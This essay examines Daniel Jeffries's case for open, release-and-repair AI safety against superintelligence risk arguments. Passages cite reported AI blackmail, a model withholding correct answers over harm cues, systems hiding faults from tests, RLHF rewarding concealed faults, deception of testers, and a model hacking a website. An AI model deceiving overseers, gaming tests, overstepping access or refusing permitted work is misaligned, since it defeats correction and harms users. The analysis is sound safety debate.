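# Daniel Jeffries on practical AI reliability and speculative alignment research

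## Who is Daniel Jeffries, and what does he count as real AI safety work?

Daniel Jeffries is a technology writer, a former chief information officer of the image-generation company Stability AI, and an advocate of open-source AI. He believes AI becomes safer the way other software does, through developers releasing it, people breaking it, and the developers fixing what broke. He has little patience with attempts to guarantee in advance that a future AI far more capable than people will do no harm. Researchers who work on that problem reply that a sufficiently capable AI might leave nobody able to make repairs.

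In this dispute, reliability means how consistently a system does what its users and makers intend in everyday use. A coding assistant that performs well in a demonstration but later deletes the wrong folder one time in fifty has a reliability problem. A guardrail is software or training that developers add to a model to block or correct unwanted inputs, outputs or actions, such as a filter that checks each generated picture for nudity before the user sees it.

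Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. It overlaps with reliability, and the two kinds of failure can look the same from outside. An assistant might fail to follow an instruction because it lost track of it, which is a reliability failure. But if it remembers the instruction and works around it because its training rewarded high test scores, it is misaligned, and better memory will not fix that.

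A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *The Problem*, where it is an AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building such systems, and they expect human extinction if anyone builds one with anything like current methods. Jeffries argues against people who hold this view.

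Iterative deployment means releasing a system in steps, watching how it fails in use, and repairing it before or during the next step. A company can also run pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests that developers run before they put the model to use. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, published so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Jeffries wants both open weights and steady repair, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot repair the copies that others have downloaded. It can alter a model for every user overnight only if it keeps the model on its own servers.

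### From Linux to AI agents

Jeffries's view of AI owes a good deal to his experience with Linux, the free operating system whose source code anyone may read and alter. He began working with it in 1998, he recounts in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, when recruiters told him that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary rival. He later joined Red Hat, a company built around Linux, when it had about 1,400 employees. Part of his job was to pitch Linux to older system administrators, who told him that only proprietary systems could be secure. He also repaired Windows servers for a living and has bad memories of them.

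Linux now runs the major clouds and almost every supercomputer, and Jeffries treats the administrators' mistake as a precedent. He thinks people who call open AI too dangerous to publish are making the same argument and will turn out to be just as wrong. The precedent shows that confident warnings about open software can be badly wrong, but not that every later warning will be. The administrators were also worried about security holes, not about strangers deliberately misusing a powerful tool.

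By October 2022 he was chief information officer of Stability AI. As of August 2026, his contributor page at the online magazine Freethink, *Daniel Jeffries*, listed him as chief executive of Kentauros AI, which develops AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software), and as managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry association. He also writes the newsletter Future History.

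His more recent writing is openly optimistic. He writes a series for Freethink called "Clear Windows", meant as an answer to the television drama *Black Mirror*, and his *A memo from the future* looks back on the present from a flourishing 2069 under the motto "Ship the impossible." In about October 2025 he published a newsletter essay titled "If We Build It, Everyone Lives", which reverses the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. "AI Writes 100% of My Code and 0% of My Code" followed about a month later.

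### The safety work he endorses

"It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again" is undated, but Jeffries probably wrote it around November 2023. He mentions DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator released that autumn, and complains about the European Union's AI Act, which was then still being negotiated. A link beneath the text leads to OpenAI's announcement of its leadership change that November. Jeffries spends most of the essay attacking people who want to restrict open models, whom he calls "well intentioned extremists", and scatters his practical proposals among the attacks.

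Jeffries describes guardrails as the product of a cycle in which users expose a model's faults and the company fixes them. When OpenAI put ChatGPT online, people tricked it, caught it making things up and posted the results. The company read the posts, improved the model and built "better guardrail code around it". Users were in effect its "free, crowdsourced product testing and QA team" (QA is quality assurance). Jeffries trusts the crowd over any hired team because people are ingenious at finding loopholes. For example, players of the video game Elden Ring soon posted videos showing how to collect 100,000 runes, the game's currency, about half an hour into play. His argument seems right for faults that people notice and enjoy showing off, but it is less convincing for a plausible wrong answer that the user believes, or for a weakness that its discoverer would rather exploit in secret.

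Jeffries also counts public scrutiny by independent researchers as real safety work, and he supports this with a comparison to cryptography. Governments protect secrets with published algorithms because more mathematicians can then look for flaws, and the United States is choosing its defences against quantum computers openly too. Jeffries calls keeping an AI model behind a company's firewall "security through obscurity", which any security professional knows is nearly worthless by itself. He adds that institutions do not stay trustworthy, since the people in them leave. His example is Equifax, the American credit bureau that leaked the personal data of about half the country and is still in business.

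Equifax is an awkward example for him, though, because the attackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source program. Its developers had already published a fix, but Equifax failed to install it, so openness alone wasn't enough to prevent the breach.

The argument is also harder to apply to models than to software. Cryptographers can read an algorithm line by line, and programmers can do the same with Linux's source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights this way. A reader commenting on Jeffries's essay compared an open model to a free program released without its source, which people can use however they like but cannot build themselves, because few developers release the training code and data. The reader asked whether Jeffries was defending open weights or open source in the full sense, and the essay moves between the two. Outsiders with the weights can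 learn things others cannot by experimenting on the model, altering it and looking at its internal activity, but "many people can see it" means less here than it does for Linux.

This kind of research into what goes on inside a model and why it produces the outputs it does is called interpretability. Jeffries says that open-source AI "is leading the way" in it, and also in making models smaller, teaching them new facts and making them forget old ones, but he names no project to support this. Its inclusion on his list is still revealing, because many alignment researchers work on interpretability and regard it as central to what they do.

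His last measure is stricter rules for machines that can kill. He writes that a company that makes self-driving cars should face "a higher degree of interpretability and risk assessment". He objects to putting much else in the same category, and scorns EU legislators for classing social media recommendation algorithms as high-risk alongside cars. He also opposes licences for AI laboratories and any ban on publishing weights.

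Even with cars, he compares the machine with human drivers, not with perfection. By his figures, human drivers kill 1.35 million people a year and injure 50 million more. If AI cut the deaths to a quarter, it would save about a million lives a year, so delaying it would also cause deaths. He returned to this theme in a Freethink essay, "Technophobia has a body count", where he accuses activists of ignoring the benefits people lose when a technology does not arrive.

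So Jeffries accepts scrutiny in proportion to the harm a machine can do. Bensinger and colleagues could accept the same principle, but they would call superintelligence the clearest case of a machine that can kill. Jeffries would reply that no such machine exists to assess. Much of their disagreement is about whether a danger has to be present in an existing product before it can justify the stricter treatment.

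### The delay of Stable Diffusion 1.5

A year before the essay, Jeffries had been on the other side of an argument about holding a model back. The first public version of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, appeared with open weights on 22 August 2022. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the model was reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan before the release date, and users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Anna Eshoo, then a member of the US House of Representatives for California, complained of an "unsafe release" in a letter to two senior White House officials, which Vote Smart keeps on file. She asked them to use whatever powers they had against such releases, including export controls.

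Users grew impatient as they waited weeks for the next version, 1.5. In a newsletter post that October, Jeffries explained that Stability AI was taking longer so it could do more to stop people from using the model illegally or to hurt others, as regulators and members of the public had pressed it to do.

Runway, a partner start-up, then released the model anyway, putting version 1.5 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Runway's researcher Patrick Esser had developed the original model with Robin Rombach of LMU Munich. The first file in Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022) is dated 20 October 2022. Stability AI asked the site to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, made the request public in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both companies to explain themselves. Runway's chief executive answered that there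 had been no breach, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request and the model stayed up.

Stability AI later listed version 1.5 as Runway's release in an account of its models. Legal responsibility for the early versions was still at issue years later. The High Court judgment in the photo agency Getty's case against the company, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), has a separate section on it.

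The delay mostly doesn't contradict what Jeffries wrote in 2023. Iterative deployment leaves room for a pause between steps, and this pause responded to abuse that people had already committed with the earlier version, rather than hypothetical abuse. The developer also chose to pause, whereas in the essay Jeffries chiefly attacks government bans and licences.

Jeffries's later views are still in some tension with what Stability AI did in October 2022, when it kept weights from the public until it judged them fit to publish. He would soon condemn others for doing the same. Users who protested on Hugging Face made arguments that he later made himself. One of them asked whether Adobe should have to build a detector for nudity and deepfakes into Photoshop. A year later Jeffries wrote that nobody bans Photoshop because it can put a celebrity's head on a naked body. Either he changed his mind about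 how much a developer owes the public before release, or he thinks a short voluntary delay is different from a closed model. The essay never mentions the episode, so it does not settle which.

The episode also shows a practical problem with repairing open models. Stable Diffusion's main guardrail was a filter that checked pictures after the model made them. Commenters in the same thread noted that anyone running the model at home could switch the filter off, and that people had learned to do so almost as soon as the previous version came out. Version 2.0 was out by 30 November, as Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, less than six weeks after Runway's upload. But Stability AI could not apply any repairs to the old version, which people had already downloaded and could keep using. When OpenAI patched ChatGPT, by contrast, every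 user got the patch. Jeffries's best example of repair after release is a closed product, and the repair was quick and complete because the company controlled the product.

### "Solved" and "speculative"

In his 2023 essay, Jeffries writes, "You cannot make AI perfectly safe," and calls anyone who expects to make anything completely safe a magical thinker. On this view, safety work never ends, and developers keep repairing faults as they appear. The essay does not support the common summary of his position, that iterative deployment has solved AI safety, and the word "solved" does not occur in it.

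Jeffries argues that real-life feedback and openness make AI "safer faster" than private testing does. He says a company could work on a chatbot in private for ten years without learning what OpenAI learned from the public. Evidence could count for or against this claim. He also makes a stronger claim, that a technology cannot improve at all until people put it into the real world. This is harder to defend, since he also wants extra risk assessment for self-driving cars.

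Hardly anyone would dispute Jeffries's claim that perfect safety is impossible, but it doesn't follow that research done in advance is a waste of effort. Engineers cannot make a bridge perfectly safe either, and they still calculate the load before they open it to traffic. Jeffries would also need to show that such research cannot lower the risk by a useful amount, and in the essay he supports that with more ridicule than argument.

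The contrast between "real" and "speculative" safety work is likewise not Jeffries's wording, and the word "speculative" does not appear in the essay. He comes closest when he says prosperity has made people paranoid about "risks real and imaginary". His most concrete example of an imaginary risk is OpenAI's early worry about political disinformation, when the most common abuse of its GPT-3 model turned out to be advertising spam. That worry was about how customers would misuse a product and had nothing to do with alignment. He is much ruder about predictions of human extinction, whose probabilities he calls made up. He distinguishes work that people can try out on a system they have from assurances about a system that nobody has built. This cannot be a division between engineers and alignment researchers, because interpretability is among the things he praises.

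## Why does he call research on superintelligence speculative, and is it?

Jeffries dismisses predictions that AI will wipe out humanity. He says that people made up the probabilities and that the arguments behind them have no basis, so nobody has to answer those arguments. He mainly criticizes MIRI. He writes that its president puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 95%, but the sentence he then quotes reports a debate over whether the figure "is more like 20% or 95%".

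### Where the numbers come from

Jeffries says no formula or statistical model produced the 95% figure, and he thinks it is worth no more than a guess at the chance that aliens will invade tomorrow. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, likewise calls the extinction thesis "a speculative hypothesis" rather than a demonstrated probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that people would doubt cardiologists who looked at the same scans and put a patient's risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction similarly run from zero to near certainty, with a mean of about 14% among those surveyed.

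It is fair to complain that the estimates are imprecise. But cardiologists ought to agree because they have seen what happened to thousands of earlier patients. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so there is no frequency to count, and a figure such as 95% mostly reflects how convinced someone is. Disagreement this wide is a good reason to be unsure, but it doesn't justify an estimate of zero.

Nor is it true that nobody has a formula. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses one in which humanity dies out only if four safeguards fail. They are a technical barrier that stops AI from becoming extremely powerful (T), a cultural barrier such as a worldwide ban (C), alignment (A), and oversight, meaning people's ability to catch and disable a dangerous AI (O). The sign ¬ means "not", and the upright bar means "given that":

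P(doom) = P(¬T) × P(¬C | ¬T) × P(¬A | ¬T, ¬C) × P(¬O | ¬T, ¬C, ¬A)

Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of failing gets about a 6% chance that all four fail, and someone who thinks each is 90% likely to fail gets about 66%. The safeguards also affect one another. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment fails, the overseers may be untrustworthy too. Raising the last safeguard's chance of failure from 50% to 90% for that reason increases the 6% to 11%. Jeffries could fairly answer that the formula replaces one guess with four, but it lets two people who disagree find the step they disagree about.

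A rough probability can still guide a decision, and Jeffries relies on one himself when he calls AI "a risk worth taking". That judgement makes sense only if he thinks the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss, is smaller than the benefit he expects. We can use his figures for road deaths to estimate how small the chance would have to be. Suppose caution delayed self-driving cars by a year, and the million people he thinks they would save died. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by roughly 1 in 8,000. This leaves out future generations and AI's other benefits, which he expects to be enormous. It also doesn't show that a delay would lower the risk at all. But the comparison requires a probability, and going ahead without naming one amounts to assuming that it is low enough.

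Jeffries compares the risk from superintelligence to the risk of driving. He gives the lifetime chance of dying in a car accident as 1 in 93 and points out that people drive anyway. Statisticians can calculate that figure because they count road deaths every year, and they can check old estimates against new counts. There is no such record for human extinction. If everyone alive ran a separate 1 in 93 risk, about 88 million people would die over several decades, and the survivors could build safer roads. A 1 in 93 chance of extinction has the same average death toll, but if it happened, no one would be left to learn from it. People can also refuse to get into a car, but they can't opt out of the risk from superintelligence, even though Jeffries praises free societies for letting people "take on risk for themselves".

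He describes the people who take extinction seriously as a "small echo chamber faction" of alignment researchers. The survey mean of 14% counts against that, though a few very high answers can pull up a mean. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport responds to several Anthropic employees who said publicly that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport thinks they are wrong, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligence. The employees may well be wrong, but they do work in AI development.

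### The Münchhausen trilemma

Philosophers named a problem about proof after Baron Münchhausen, who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair in a tall story. If someone keeps asking for the reason behind a claim, the answers can go on forever, go in a circle, or stop at an assumption, and none of these is a proof.

Jeffries says arguments for an AI apocalypse fall "squarely" into this trap. He says they assume a point that nobody can refute "because it hasn't or won't happen", loop back to it, and trail off into a "regressive chain of bullshit". He doesn't show where any particular argument is circular. Philosophers use the trilemma to ask whether anyone can prove anything. It can't separate bad arguments from good ones, because it works against every claim, including his own claim that more intelligence is better "nearly across the board".

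His phrase about refutation is itself circular if he means that the disaster won't happen, because that assumes what he set out to show. If he means only that it hasn't happened yet, then the prediction is untested, but so is his own prediction that AI will revolutionise health care.

A more careful worry is that the arguments have too many steps. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) distrusts chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts. Every step has to hold, and a chain of ten steps that are each 90% likely holds only about 35% of the time. Sempere adds that a conclusion about an AI of almost unlimited intelligence may not help anyone decide what to do about the next few models. This is a good reason to be less confident, but a 35% chance of extinction would still be alarming.

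### Refusing to argue, and a better argument

Jeffries also rejects the demand that critics engage the argument on its merits. He writes that if someone is screaming that the sky is made of ice cream, he doesn't need to spend "a single nanosecond" on the claim. He cites a review of Amanda Montell's book *Cultish*, about the language of fanatical groups, and warns that even using his opponents' vocabulary is a trap. People have to ration their attention, but refusing to engage is reasonable only once someone has shown that the argument is as empty as the one about ice cream. Jeffries refuses instead of showing this. He also wants governments to disregard the argument, so he should give them a reason.

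In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the tacit assumptions behind research on superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the strongest case on Jeffries's side in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they quote Yudkowsky and Soares's book at length and try to answer it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the outcome.

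Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that already exists. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about today's models. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI strange preferences, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to foresee. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They think upbringing is a closer comparison. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

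The book's online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic outbursts from the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are rare and recognisably human vices, which makes them poor evidence of alien motives. Critics of their essay reply that an immensely powerful AI would be dangerous enough even with ordinary human selfishness. They also say that several goals can fit the same training examples, however finely training adjusts the parameters, and that these goals might lead to different behaviour only in new situations.

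Barnett and colleagues' best point is that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to count evidence in only one direction. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehaviour as support for their theory, but when a model is friendly, they say it learned to sound that way and that this reveals little. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies of plotting to poison the office.

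The suspicion has some logic. Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. Developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so a chatbot will sound friendly whether its motives are good or bad, while blackmail is more surprising from a model with good motives. But this can't explain away everything that models do well. Millions of people give them unfamiliar tasks and new tools every day. If hidden hostile motives would sometimes show under those conditions, the absence of any sign of them is evidence against them. If they would never show until it was too late, no observation of current models could count against the theory. It might still be true, but MIRI's writers would find it hard to justify being nearly certain of it.

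### Would engineers do it differently?

Some people who worry about extinction also want alignment research to look more like engineering. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who counts himself among them, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" such clever people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a written specification, with hundreds of pages on how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error to accept. An alignment researcher who worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021 replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI as capable as a very able person.) Colleagues at the firm built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and part of the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's corona.

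These engineers first established exactly what a device had to do and what conditions it would meet, from heat and vibration to deliberate attack. Then they built models that predicted the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its parts. The models allowed for parts failing, so the design usually needed spares, safety margins and inspections. Next, the engineers ran simulations and laboratory tests. They wanted measurements rather than a simple pass, because a gap between measurement and prediction would reveal something they had overlooked. They then ran realistic full-scale tests where possible. During construction, staff checked the product against the design and the design against the real need, and they investigated near misses as well as faults. The Parker team couldn't test its component in the corona beforehand, but the component worked there the first time.

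This process starts from a specification, and nobody can write one for a general AI. An engineer can require a sensor to report a quantity every few milliseconds within a given error. The post contrasts this with an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented one. Such an AI would be valuable because it could come up with things like that. Also, nobody understands AI models well enough to predict from their parts how they will behave in conditions unlike their tests.

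A specification could instead list only what the AI must not do. The post's author answers that a clever AI following the letter of the list would find loopholes. If it reliably followed the spirit, he argues, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. This goes too far, since even a well-meaning employee needs to be told the rules on customer data. One commenter noted that writing ever longer specifications is a large part of safety work on products like ChatGPT. Another recommended Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, in which engineers specify the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. A third proposed making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks. The author called that better than nothing but compared it to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. The car might be 99.99% reliable there and still fail at high speed in cold rain.

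The author calls engineering standards the "bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time. Jeffries's cycle of release and repair is a looser kind of engineering, which suits chatbots because most of their failures do little harm. The Parker team did so much theoretical work because it could not fix the component once it was near the sun. By that standard, trying to understand an AI before anyone depends on it is ordinary engineering caution. Alignment researchers should be embarrassed by how little of that understanding they have so far.

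Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to an engineer's safety case. The company argues in numbered claims, including that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. This is the kind of rubric Jeffries said nobody had, though the claims use phrases like "somewhat likely" where an aircraft engineer would want failure rates.

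### Experiments on existing models

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked at OpenAI, took a middle position in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published in January 2025. He doubts that safety methods which show no signs of working on current models will work on later ones, and Jeffries would presumably agree. But Barak doesn't expect AI to become safe without deliberate effort. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per distance travelled roughly a hundredfold, and now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. He expected AI to reach a human level of technical ability within two to four years, so learning to make it safe at aviation's pace would take far too long.

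Like Achiam, Barak wants detailed specifications. He thinks AI should obey them as reliably as the stakes require, even when given hostile input, and should do what ordinary people would find reasonable in cases they don't cover. He admits nobody knows how to achieve this. He gives interpretability, which Jeffries praises, only a supporting role. He also thinks humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence as long as aligned ones outmatch it. Much of his confidence in testing methods on today's systems comes from his assumption that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of them. According to the post on high-reliability engineering, the dangerous kind of AI will probably be something other than a language model. If that is right, researchers will learn much less from today's tests.

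Plenty of alignment research now passes Barak's test. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) for detecting harm interacted with a feature for refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

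The researchers call such results preliminary, and answering a two-choice quiz is far from superintelligence. But alignment researchers worry about capable systems that hold back what they know, and here a team produced a simple form of that behaviour, measured it and largely reversed it, so Jeffries's complaint that there is no data doesn't apply to work like this.

The large laboratories have moved in the same direction. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to practical problems on which experiments could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team once aimed mainly to explain fully how models work but now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within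 six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Another is that Anthropic has had real misconduct by its models to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed some of these incidents to both poor operational security and misalignment, so practical safety work and alignment research had to deal with the same events.

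Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has partly conceded Jeffries's point about the period when Jeffries was writing. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei compared studying alignment risks on the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from bacteria, and called that year's open letter for a pause premature. He has since come to see a need to slow down, partly because AI systems now help to build their successors.

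Shapira, who expects superintelligence in less than ten years, objects to this research from the opposite side. In *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, Shapira dismisses the vast majority of safety research as "psychoanalysis" and says nobody is working out how people could stay in control of something better than they are at steering events. Experiments on current models help with that problem only if the findings carry over to much more capable models, which no experiment on current models can confirm. Assuming that they will is speculative, but Jeffries makes the same assumption when he expects the kind of repair that worked on ChatGPT to keep working on its successors.

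## Must AI be released before its problems can be found and fixed?

Jeffries expects repair after release to keep working because he thinks every technology has improved that way. "To fix problems we have to put AI into the real world," Jeffries writes in his 2023 essay. Step by step, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can imagine in advance all the ways an AI system will fail.
2. The public finds more of the failures than any closed team can.
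3. The failures that a closed team does imagine are usually not the ones that happen.
4. Developers can fix only the failures they know about.
5. So developers have to release an AI system in order to make it safe.

Few alignment researchers would deny that users find faults that testers miss. But Jeffries's conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that somebody can still fix the system after a failure. And if users find more faults than testers do, that is a reason to release a system at some point, but it doesn't establish how much a developer should test it first.

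### What OpenAI learned from its users

Jeffries's main example is again ChatGPT, whose made-up answers people posted online for OpenAI to fix. He says the company "couldn't have done any of that behind closed doors", and that even a million of the best hackers and thieves in one room would not think of every way to abuse a system. But OpenAI already knew about the made-up answers, because its launch announcement in November 2022 warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect ones. The public did not discover that problem, though it helped a great deal by supplying a huge number of examples, as well as tricks for getting round the guardrails.

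His other example is GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI opened to selected customers in 2020. The company feared disinformation but mostly encountered spam. He takes this from a *Fortune* article that quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI also didn't realize that people would want the model to write programs until it noticed them doing so. Jeffries concludes that the company had wasted its time on an imaginary problem.

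Murati was talking about the most common abuse, which isn't necessarily the most harmful. Spammers send millions of messages because each one is worth so little, but a propagandist may need only one convincing forgery. OpenAI also kept a waiting list for GPT-3 and reviewed customers' planned uses, so the company's worry about propagandists may partly explain why there were so few.

Covert influence operations later used OpenAI's models, and by June 2024 the company had closed accounts belonging to five of them, two Russian and the others Chinese, Iranian and Israeli. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, discussed OpenAI's report in a round-up on the LessWrong page *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?* The operators mostly used the models for translation, headlines, editing and debugging, and OpenAI believed that none of them had gained much of an audience.

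The operators also faked engagement and passed off AI-written content as the work of invented people. All five groups had geopolitical aims, and Mowshowitz found it highly implausible that nobody was using the same methods for other purposes, such as manipulating share prices. OpenAI has continued to report such bans.

So the misuse OpenAI feared did come later, though the campaigns it has caught look modest. Jeffries could fairly point out that OpenAI caught some of them through real use. In the 2024 cases, the operators kept making requests that the models refused, and the repeated refusals helped expose them. OpenAI could see this only because the models ran on its own servers.

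### One failure in 10 million uses

Some arithmetic shows how strong Jeffries's case is for ordinary faults. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect another, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million uses. Testers who try the system 100,000 times have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then uses the system 100 million times, the fault will almost certainly occur, about ten times on average. Even if all 100,000 tests succeed, the testers can be 95% confident only that the overall failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

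But testers don't have to wait for accidents. If they choose inputs that are each 1,000 times as likely to cause the failure as an ordinary use, their 100,000 tests are as likely to find it as 100 million ordinary uses. Jeffries would answer that testers need to know where to look, and he would be right about faults that nobody suspects.

The case for release is much weaker if the first failure is irreversible. Ten wrong answers in 100 million are a nuisance that the company can fix. If each failure is a catastrophe, the same failure rate makes one almost certain over 100 million uses, and the company discovers the fault only when the catastrophe happens. A trial release of 100,000 uses doesn't help much. It carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and if nothing goes wrong, the company has learned very little about the next 100 million uses. The company would have to find the fault some other way,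 perhaps by studying how the system works or by provoking a milder version in a laboratory.

More uses don't help if the system never fails while anyone is watching, because a safe system and one that conceals its faults would produce the same clean record. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, gives an example from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the simulation at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then started to climb again. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs. These tiny programs had no plans, so a system can conceal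 its faults without intending to.

Real use sometimes exposes behaviour that tests miss. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests, and American researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. That supports Jeffries up to a point. But Volkswagen had been selling the cars for several years by then, and the researchers had an instrument that measured the pollution directly, while nobody has a comparable instrument for an AI's motives.

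### Where trial and error breaks down

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that people in most technical fields succeed by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong. Wentworth, Korzekwa, Yudkowsky and others have answered the case for trial and error, but none of them was replying to Jeffries.

Wentworth reasons that if people can see an AI's problems and fix them, humanity probably survives. If AI does kill everyone, the most likely cause is a breakdown somewhere in this cycle of finding and fixing problems, so researchers who want to prevent extinction should work on the ways it could break down. This advice about where an extra researcher can do the most good could be sound even if the cycle will probably work, so it isn't evidence that a breakdown is likely. Wentworth also assumes that whenever a problem can be fixed, someone will do the unglamorous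 work of fixing it, which is the work Jeffries cares about.

He lists two familiar ways for the cycle to fail. AI might become much more capable so suddenly that the first such system has to be right the first time, or an AI might behave well to deceive its testers. But he is more interested in a duller problem, which he compares to one at a software company. An executive, tired of error messages, pays programmers to reduce the number on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting the rest. The customers are no better off, and now the executive can't see what is wrong.

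Wentworth thinks developers do the same to AI when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to produce outputs that score well. Raters have blind spots, so training rewards faults they miss, even if the model is neither clever nor malicious. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" for this reason. OpenAI built ChatGPT, Jeffries's best example of visible repair, using this method, which Wentworth expects to hide faults.

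Jeffries has a decent answer to this. The people who posted ChatGPT's mistakes were not OpenAI's raters and had every incentive to embarrass the company, so they were more like the executive's angry customers than the dashboard. A public release can therefore correct some of the blindness that Wentworth describes, but not blindness to mistakes that fool both users and raters.

Wentworth also worries that people won't know what to look for. He imagines asking a future AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. It works, and he shares the plans before anyone realises that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI would have said so if he had asked. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that became clear only after decades of widespread use. This fits Jeffries's claim that real use reveals problems a laboratory can't, but by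 then the harm had been done. Wentworth's description of the problem as "nonobvious" isn't quite fair, because the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson both foresaw it and warned about lead in petrol in 1925, though manufacturers went on selling it.

Yudkowsky objects that developers have to get the "first critical try" right. He grants that they can learn a lot from weak systems, because mistakes with those don't kill everybody. But at some point they will run a system that can kill everybody, and if they have made a serious mistake with that one, they can't use what they learn from it. He also expects some problems not to appear until then. For example, an AI that couldn't overpower its developers has no occasion to show whether it would if it could. Yudkowsky asks for far less than the guarantee of "100% safe" AI that Jeffries says his opponents want. He has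 said he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are nowhere near achieving even that.

Korzekwa objects to waiting until release to find and fix problems, because a sufficiently capable AI could do damage while its developer was still training or testing it. *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem* reports a real case, in which an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

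### Are there enough small steps?

Developers could try to avoid a single critical attempt by expanding an AI's role in small steps. They would let it work a little longer, on slightly more important tasks, with slightly less supervision, and check the results before going further. At each step, its good behaviour would have to carry over only to conditions slightly different from those already tested. Developers could also use each model to help supervise the next. Some evidence suggests that good behaviour carries over well. When OpenAI trained a model on several thousand examples of following instructions, the model behaved better across a wide range of language tasks.

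In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz accepts releasing models in steps for now, with proper precautions. He was responding to OpenAI's statement that if AI improves continuously, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". He doubts that improvement will stay continuous. New models can have abilities that defeat the precautions used on old ones, and he thinks several past releases, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, were plausibly jumps of this kind.

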